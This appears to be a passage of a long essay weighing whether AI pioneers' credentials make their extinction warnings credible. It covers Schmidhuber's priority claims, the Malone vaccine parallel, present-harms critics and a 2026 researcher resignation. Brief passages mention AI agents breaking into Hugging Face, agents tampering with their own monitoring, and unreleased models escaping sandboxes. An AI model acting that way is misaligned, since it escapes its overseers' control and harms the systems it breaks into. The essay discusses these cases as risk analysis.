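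Hinton's best-known forecast, that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, did fail, and that is at least evidence about how well he forecasts. In his answer, Hinton also appealed to how past predictions had turned out, saying that a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, but "it's all happened." His answer would be stronger if he could point to a dated prediction of his own.

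### Schmidhuber's view of AI risk

Schmidhuber disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about the danger of AI as well as about credit for deep learning. In May 2023, the month Hinton left Google, he told The Guardian that AI's advance was inevitable and that people should embrace it. He told Forbes that the AI arms race was a far smaller threat to humanity's existence than nuclear warheads.

He repeated the comparison in July 2024, telling 田 that AI could be a weapon, as cheap drones had shown, but did not currently pose new existential threats, and that people should be much more afraid of hydrogen bombs. When 田 asked whether humanity could afford any mistakes with more advanced AI, he replied that nobody gives up having children because one of them might become a serial killer, and that people can bring up both children and AIs to be friendly and rational. The comparison with children is weaker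 than it sounds, because a badly brought-up AI, unlike a child, could make many copies of itself.

Schmidhuber also expects AI to become so cheap that no company can monopolise it. The forum post *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes his estimate that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $5 billion in ten years, so everyone will own powerful AI. That would ease LeCun's fear that a few companies will control what people read, but it would add to Bengio's fear of misuse because terrorists would have powerful AI too.

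His long-term forecast is less comforting. He expects companies to build robots that mine raw materials, repair one another and copy themselves, because the owners will become very rich. He then expects most AIs to leave Earth for the greater resources of space and take over the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe, "in a way where humans cannot follow". In organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares the change to the origin of life.

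Schmidhuber has given different accounts of how these AIs will regard people. One appears in the headline of a 2017 article in The Hindu, *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In 2023 he told The Guardian that AI would lose interest in humans. The two statements may be compatible if the interest fades, but neither attitude would keep people safe. Scientists are very interested in the laboratory mice they experiment on, and builders who clear a forest can kill its beetles without having any interest in them.

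Schmidhuber is therefore closer to Hinton than his reassuring tone suggests. Both expect machines to become much cleverer than people, and Schmidhuber sounds more certain that people won't remain in charge. He is calmer mainly because he expects the machines to leave Earth. But robots that mine materials and copy themselves would have to start here, and he doesn't explain why they would leave before doing any harm.

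### Would an earlier inventor mean less understanding?

Even if Schmidhuber is right about every date, that does not change how well Hinton understands backpropagation. A person who works out a method without knowing it exists has to solve much the same problems as the first inventor. Someone who learned the method from a book and then used it for thirty years may also come to know it better than the book's author did.

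The first inventor may also have had a different use in mind. Linnainmaa published his method as a way to track how rounding errors build up in a computer's calculations. He was not training neural networks, so being first gave him no experience of what they learn. Hinton gained that experience by training networks with backpropagation, and it is more relevant to AI risk than priority is.

Dettmers (2017), a machine learning researcher writing about how to share credit for deep learning, argues that having an idea, communicating it and making it work are equally important. All three may deserve equal credit, but people learn different things from each. A person who makes an idea work finds out where it fails, which someone who only publishes it may never learn.

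Losing a priority dispute would reduce a pioneer's authority more if he had copied a result he didn't understand, but Schmidhuber doesn't accuse Hinton of that. According to Analytics India Magazine, he began his attack on Hinton's Honda Prize by granting that Hinton had made significant contributions to deep learning. Hinton's admission that he didn't know the history of his own method raises a smaller doubt, because someone who overlooks earlier work in his own field may overlook more in political science or epidemiology.

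### Would it show dishonesty?

If the pioneers knowingly withheld credit, listeners would have some reason to doubt their honesty elsewhere. The expert in the earlier example warns in 75% of cases where extinction is coming and 25% of cases where it isn't, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If there is a 20% chance that he is a publicity seeker who would warn in either case, those figures rise to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 80% and 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 40%, and the ratio falls to 2.

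| Chance that he would warn in either case | Likelihood ratio | A listener who starts at 5% ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 14% |
| 20% | 2 | 10% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 7% |
| 100% | 1 | 5% |

Even complete proof of dishonesty would be an undercutter in Pollock's sense, so it only returns the listener to 5%.

The evidence of dishonesty is mixed. Schmidhuber can point to surveys that still omit Linnainmaa and Amari years after he complained, but a man greedy for credit would probably not say publicly that he has had too much of it. Being grudging with citations is also a different fault from inventing a danger to humanity, and many vain scientists report their results truthfully.

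The charge would also weaken LeCun's reassurance, since Schmidhuber accuses him of the same thing. If a listener applies the 20% discount to both men, Hinton's ratio falls from 3 to 2 and LeCun's rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so their opinions still cancel exactly.

### Would it discredit the prize committees?

According to Marcus, Steve Hanson, a longtime defender of Hinton, agrees that the Nobel committee "didn't know the N[eural] N[etwork] history very well". If so, the prize is a less reliable sign of who originated an idea. That matters much more to a television viewer who knows only that Hinton won the Nobel Prize than to someone who has seen his other work, such as the network he and his students entered in the 2012 contest.

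A prize committee can also honor the right discovery but credit the wrong person. Amari's supporters want him to have the credit for the Hopfield network, and they don't deny its importance. The prize gave Hinton little authority on extinction, so a mistake about Amari would reduce that authority only slightly.

### When is the dispute merely personal?

The soundness of Bengio's argument about instrumental goals does not depend on who invented attention, so saying that Bengio failed to cite Schmidhuber does not answer it. Personal standing is equally irrelevant to the priority dispute itself. Ciavarella, in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*, reposted Schmidhuber's charge on an engineering blog and remarked that Schmidhuber's own record was "strange", with few papers in top journals. But where Schmidhuber publishes has no bearing on whether Amari published in 1972.

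The dispute is relevant when someone offers credit as the reason to believe a warning. If a campaigner says that Hinton must be right because he invented backpropagation, it is fair to reply that he didn't, and Hinton would say so himself. That reply rebuts the campaigner's argument but doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

### If Schmidhuber had the credit

Critics who go further and cite Schmidhuber as the true inventor can't consistently object in principle when other people defer to inventors. If inventing deep learning doesn't make anyone an authority on extinction, it doesn't make Schmidhuber one either. Critics who think it does confer that authority have to argue about citations instead.

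The second option has odd results. Suppose a listener starts at 5% and hears Hinton's warning (a likelihood ratio of 3), Bengio's partly independent warning (1.5) and LeCun's dismissal (1/3). These multiply her odds by 1.5 and bring her to about 7%. She then reads Schmidhuber's reports, decides that he deserves all the credit, and replaces the three opinions with his. If his reassurance also has a ratio of 1/3, she drops to under 2%. Without learning anything about AI, she has cut her estimate of the danger by about three-quarters because of what people did or didn't cite in the 1980s.

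She would also be misreading Schmidhuber, who gives much of the credit to others. He told 田, "You need an entire civilization to build an AI," and included the gamers whose demand drove the development of faster chips. If credit confers authority, then by his account she should also find out what Linnainmaa and Amari thought about extinction. Ivakhnenko died in 2007, long before ChatGPT, so he could not have commented on current systems.

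A critic can still consistently cite Schmidhuber by telling a campaigner, "If you trust inventors, you should listen to this one as well." The critic would be pointing out a problem in the campaigner's reasoning, which doesn't entitle the critic to feel reassured about AI risk.

### Confessing a sin to claim the credit

Another suspicion is that pioneers warn about an invention to claim credit for it. After the Second World War, Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that physicists had "known sin". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, is supposed to have said, "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported this in his 1976 memoirs, almost twenty years after von Neumann's death, and the wording varies slightly in other versions.

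Ulam was not a neutral witness. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stanislaus Ulam's Interview (1979)*, he complains about Oppenheimer's wordiness, which he and some other scientists found pompous. Von Neumann himself supported Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing over his security clearance.

*Of Martians, aerodynamics, and fathering the bomb* (Bernstein, 2007) describes behaviour that fits the remark. Oppenheimer often claimed not to want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but he was also frequently proud of his part in it. Edward Teller disliked being called the father of the hydrogen bomb, yet wanted people to believe that he, not Ulam, had made the crucial breakthrough. Bernstein, a historian, suggests that quibbling over the word "father" let Teller seem modest while still denying Ulam credit, though he admits this is speculative.

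In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied von Neumann's remark to AI researchers in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Guzman (2023) reports in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that he wanted people to stop "freaking out" about AI. Andreessen suggested that confessing to a terrible invention is the most dramatic way to claim importance without seeming to boast. He thought this explained why some people warn about AI while they build and fund it, and advised readers to watch their actions instead of their words.

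By that test, the suspicion fits the heads of AI companies better than Hinton, who had left Google a month earlier, or Bengio, who was moving into safety research. Hinton's regret about his life's work implies that the work was important. But if he were warning people to claim credit, he would have little reason to keep disclaiming credit for backpropagation.

People can also claim credit by praising an invention. Schmidhuber told 田 that a taxi driver's translation app in China relied on research from his laboratory, and that the G, P and T in ChatGPT all go back to his work in 1990 and 1991. Andreessen made money from technology companies and stood to make more if AI did save the world. If listeners discount warnings because the speaker may want to seem important, they should discount reassurances from inventors and investors for the same reason.

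Even when the suspicion is correct, it is weak evidence about the danger. Oppenheimer may have wanted credit for the bomb, for example, but it had still destroyed two cities.

### Robert Malone and the mRNA vaccines

The closest parallel to using priority disputes against the pioneers comes from medicine. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. In the late 1980s Robert Malone, a graduate student at the Salk Institute in California, mixed mRNA with droplets of fat and got cells in a dish to absorb it and make the protein. He published the result with two colleagues in 1989. The next year he co-authored a paper showing that mouse muscle could make proteins from injected RNA. Both were real advances, but neither produced a vaccine.

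In 2021 Malone became one of the best-known critics of the Covid vaccines. He presented himself as the inventor of mRNA vaccines, and many of his hosts introduced him that way. He warned on the podcast *DarkHorse* that June that the spike protein, which the vaccines instruct cells to make, was toxic to cells. At the end of the year he repeated his criticisms of the vaccination campaign to Joe Rogan's much larger audience. Malone argued for his own authority much as other people argue for Hinton's.

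Many of the replies disputed Malone's role in inventing mRNA vaccines. In September 2021, Elie Dolgin's history of the vaccines in *Nature* credited Malone's experiments as an early step but described decades of work by hundreds of researchers. Among them were Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, who won a Nobel Prize in 2023 for finding in 2005 how to alter mRNA so that it no longer provoked a violent immune reaction. *The New York Times* headlined a 2022 profile of Malone "The Latest Covid Misinformation Star Says He Invented the Vaccines".

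Other replies dealt with the vaccines. In Pfizer's trial, which had more than 43,000 participants in two groups of nearly equal size, 162 people who received a placebo developed Covid, compared with 8 who received the vaccine, a reduction of about 95%. Once millions of people had been vaccinated, doctors found a rare side effect, inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men. Julia Gargano and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in July 2021 that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would cause 39 to 47 cases of this inflammation and prevent about 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid.

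Only the second kind of reply addressed what Malone had said about safety. The numbers in the trial would have been the same whether he had invented the entire vaccine himself or never worked in a laboratory. Gargano's estimate compared a genuine harm with the benefits, so it allowed for the possibility that a critic was partly right, which an argument about who did what in 1989 can't do.

Disputing Malone's role was still fair, because he was using it as evidence and some listeners had no other reason to believe him. But people who replied that the real inventors, Karikó and Weissman, supported the vaccines were still asking those listeners to trust someone for being an inventor. The dispute did not end Malone's influence. In June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed him to the committee that advises the government on vaccines.

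Hinton differs from Malone in two ways. He disclaims the invention people most often credit him with, so correcting the record takes away nothing he has claimed. His warning as a whole also can't be tested in a controlled trial, because dangerous AI could affect the whole world and leave no control group. Critics who lack that kind of evidence may dispute his credit instead, but they would do better to test the parts of his warning that can be tested, such as whether agents given harmless goals try to gain control that their task doesn't require.

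## Other claims to be heard on AI risk

Most of the people who could run such tests, or who have already measured damage from AI, did not invent deep learning. They have other claims to be heard, each relevant to some questions but not others.

| Ground for being heard | What it helps a person know | What it leaves open | Who presses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a technique | How networks learn in general | What a particular model has learned, and how people will respond | Journalists and campaigners |
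| Documenting present harms | What AI already does to people, and how companies treat complaints | Whether future AI will seek control | Critics of Hinton, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru |
| Studying AI risk | The arguments, objections and experiments | How likely extinction is | Safety researchers such as Yampolskiy |
| Working at an AI company | Unreleased models and colleagues' private opinions | What will happen outside the company in later years | Departing employees, and Bengio on their behalf |
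| Bearing the risk | What one stands to gain or lose | How large the risk is | Advocates of public control, including Bengio |

### Researchers who documented present harms

As a student, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that face-detection software often missed her dark-skinned face but worked when she put on a white Halloween mask. She and Gebru later tested programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for white men. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours after a facial-recognition program wrongly matched her to a suspect.

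In 2020 Gebru helped lead a Google team working on AI ethics. She wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, warning that language models trained on text from the internet would absorb its prejudices. Google told her to take its employees' names off the paper, and she lost her job in the dispute that followed. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

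Hinton's warning reached the front page of The New York Times more than two years later. Margaret Mitchell, who also lost her job at Google after Gebru's departure, complained that he was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". According to *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), she meant discrimination, hate speech and fake pornography. Bender said that people like Hinton "would rather think about this imaginary sci-fi villain" than about their own part in present harms. The blog Disconnect, which quotes Bender, adds that Hinton's success in advancing AI is no reason to ask him about its effects on society.

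Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, made the most direct attack on treating inventor status as a source of authority. She had helped organise Google employees against a military contract before leaving the company in 2019. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that the earliest and best-grounded warnings had generally come from women, particularly women of color, and had been easy to ignore. She summed up the reaction to Hinton as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

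Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over. When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by this, he said that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but that people urgently needed to confront those too. He also said he had not commented on Gebru's firing because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

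In reply to Hinton's remark on CNN, Whittaker said that present harms weren't existential to him, a rich man with investments in AI companies. Hinton uses "existential" to mean a threat to the survival of humanity, while Whittaker uses it to mean a threat to somebody's life or livelihood. Extinction is obviously worse than a wrongful arrest in Hinton's sense, but he was comparing only the size of the two harms and not their probability, which is 100% for wrongful arrests because AI has already contributed to some.

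The researchers on present harms also have experience relevant to extinction risk, because it is evidence about whether people would stop a dangerous AI. Whittaker argued that warnings work only if the people who give them are safe from retaliation, and she and Gebru had seen how one large company treated employees who objected.

Their arguments are weaker when they dismiss the danger. Whittaker said in 2023 that she saw no evidence that large models were conscious and that people could still unplug the servers. But Bengio's argument about instrumental goals doesn't require consciousness, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone shut them down. Nor can we predict how an agent will behave in 2030 from careful measurements of facial-recognition software in 2018.

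### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics also claim that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the damage AI is already doing. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Biddle (2026) similarly complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology world is too busy imagining doomsday to notice a real danger between nuclear powers. His example is also a possible catastrophe, so the dispute isn't always between small present harms and large future ones.

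Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing investment in AI and letting technology executives dominate the policy debate. They found no evidence that such talk increases investment. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. More money for AI could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

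Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All of them then rated what AI might do.

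The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause them. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

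One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three or four tests would come out positive by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

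So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about discrimination, at least for the few minutes an experiment lasts. Institutions may behave differently, because a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose a subject, while a person can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

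Laws provide some evidence for and against the claim. The EU's AI Act restricts facial recognition and hiring software and also regulates the most powerful models, so legislators can address both kinds of harm together. But California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It would not protect an employee in Gebru's position, with a paper about bias in language models. Researchers could test the claim properly by counting hearings, grants and enforcement cases on each kind of harm before and after May 2023.

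### Safety researchers and philosophers

The main arguments for extinction risk came before deep learning's success. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of the argument about instrumental goals in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2014 book. These writers and the safety researchers who followed them know the arguments and objections better than most inventors of AI methods do.

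For years they got little respect for that knowledge. Even in July 2023, a *Washington Post* article that Price quotes traced the fear of AI to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". Price answers that the people raising this fear included many of the field's leading scientists. Before Hinton and Bengio spoke out, an editor who knew nothing about the subject could reasonably suppose that eminent AI researchers had considered the arguments and rejected them. Once the two had supported the arguments, an editor could no longer reasonably suppose this, although the arguments had hardly changed.

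In an open letter to AI researchers in October 2026, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues" because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning. If other leading researchers did the same, their lack of concern before 2023 was poor evidence that AI was safe. His admission is also a reason for caution about his present views, since motivated reasoning could affect those too.

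The main objection to treating safety researchers as authorities is that the field attracts people who are already worried. Suppose 1,000 people read the arguments and 100 find them convincing. Half of those 100 take up safety research, but only nine of the 900 unconvinced readers do. The field then has 59 members, 85% of whom believe in the danger, although 90% of the original readers did not. Surveying the field would provide almost no evidence about the quality of the arguments.

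The same selection affects many specialist fields. It makes the number of specialists who hold a view less informative, but it doesn't make their research worthless. If a safety researcher shows that an agent tampers with its own monitoring, a sceptic can repeat the experiment, whereas nobody can check an estimate that the chance of extinction is 30% in that way.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, and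 that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also said that the people building AI fear it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisted that this claim was not a marketing stunt.

Constantin reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people within days. By Wednesday night he was on CNN. *Newsnight* interviewed Hinton the same day and asked him about a 10% figure. It matched the estimate that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had just given in support of Coxon, so Hinton was, unusually, commenting on the estimate of someone much less famous.

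Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader at the company, said that more senior employees were more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar posts from other current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and asked what had taken them so long.

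Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak. He told Axios that he left two months before he would have received them, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This is better evidence of sincerity than Hinton's long-planned retirement from Google, but it doesn't show that Coxon is right.

Bengio argued that people should take such warnings seriously. His reason, 董 reports, was that scientists at the leading companies usually notice a model's risks months before the public can use it. This is a good reason to believe an employee who says that an unreleased model can break out of a sandbox. Early access is less help in judging Coxon's main fear. He told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, rather than by what current models could do, and seeing a model a few months early is much less useful for predicting 2030 than for predicting the following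 spring.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he attributed such talk to fear of change and thought that the free market and cooperation between industry and government could limit the harm. Michael was leading the effort to get the American military to adopt AI faster. He had also helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over safeguards on military use, after which the Pentagon declared the company a threat to its supply chain. His position gave him reasons to dislike the warning, but that doesn't make the warning true. His explanation of why people were afraid also didn't address whether their fear was justified.

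Marcus (2026) made a more useful criticism in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and accepted that Coxon, having worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, could testify to what people there think. Hubinger's post corroborated Coxon's account. But Marcus saw little reason to believe that people at these companies understood much outside their technical work. He wrote that they were imagining a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work, and that Coxon had not explained how a superintelligent machine would kill everybody.

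Coxon's best-known sentence therefore contains two claims, one about what the builders of AI believe and one that they are right. He is a good witness to the first, but the second depends partly on politics, weapons and disease, which the builders have mostly not studied. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, was struck by how casually employees shared their personal estimates of the probability of extinction. In the site's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he called them a "very strange niche community", but he also warned fellow critics of the industry against dismissing everything they said as a sales trick.

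Repetition can make the second claim sound firmer than it was. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) points out that Coxon said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that people tend to drop the word when they turn the warning into a date. He adds that evidence AI could help cause a major cyberattack doesn't establish the probability of extinction.

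Coxon's warning about AI reached more than 100 million people without an inventor behind it. His first sentence did name Anthropic, which gave him another credential. The timing also helped, because the summer's break-ins had already made people nervous. Earlier researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, but Nolan thinks the difference this time was that senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

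His new standing soon extended beyond the media, and on 5 October he and other former insiders testified to the New York City Council. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that a former OpenAI researcher compared the companies' safety fixes to duct tape that would later fall off. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

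### Estimating a risk and accepting one

Even if the companies had given the council a number, someone would still have had to decide whether it was low enough. A surgeon can tell a patient that 2% of people die during an operation, but it is up to the patient to decide whether relief from pain is worth that risk. The surgeon's skill gives her no authority over how much the pain matters. Similarly, before the *Challenger* disaster, the engineers' 1 in 100 was an estimate, while the managers' 1 in 100,000 was a target that no measurement could have shown to be right.

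People who agree about the size of a risk can reasonably disagree about whether to take it. Suppose rapid progress in AI brings a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, but also medicines that halve everyone's chance of dying from other causes. For a seriously ill man who would otherwise have a 40% chance of dying in that time, the chance of survival would rise from 60% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). For a healthy woman of 20 who would otherwise have a 1% chance of dying, it would fall from 99% to about 90%. If each cares only about staying alive, he should want the progress and she should not. Knowing how neural networks learn doesn't help settle whose interest should prevail, or how much weight to give people not yet born.

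Hinton's answer to Gebru mixed a technical judgement with a judgement about values. His belief that machines may take over is an estimate, and he can offer technical reasons for it. How to divide public effort between a possible catastrophe and the people AI is already harming is partly a question of values, and on values he has no more authority than anyone else.

The public has a claim to be heard because it has to live with the result. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that in November 2026 Bengio complained that humanity had become a guinea pig in a large experiment and called for public control of AI. Doctors need the consent of each person they experiment on. Eight billion people can't each have a veto over AI, because a single refusal would stop everything, so in practice governments decide. Their decision is an imperfect substitute for individual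 consent, since American voters can't speak for Kenyans and children can't vote.

Surveys give a rough idea of what people want. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement that Hinton and Bengio had signed. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey. People can call something a priority in a poll without giving anything up for it, and neither survey measured what they would give up. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms, from discrimination to extinction, and about how fast AI should advance. The voters thought the harms were more likely and more serious than the experts did, and wanted slower development. The experts may well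 be right about how likely the harms are, but the voters could still reasonably want more caution.

At present AI companies make much of this decision themselves. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and still works for Anthropic, which is building more powerful AI. His expertise may support the estimate, but it doesn't give him or Anthropic the right to accept such a risk for everyone else. Anthropic's defence, as Coxon describes it, is that a less careful company would otherwise build such AI first. That is a prediction about how rivals and governments will behave, and governments could make it false by restraining all the companies at once.
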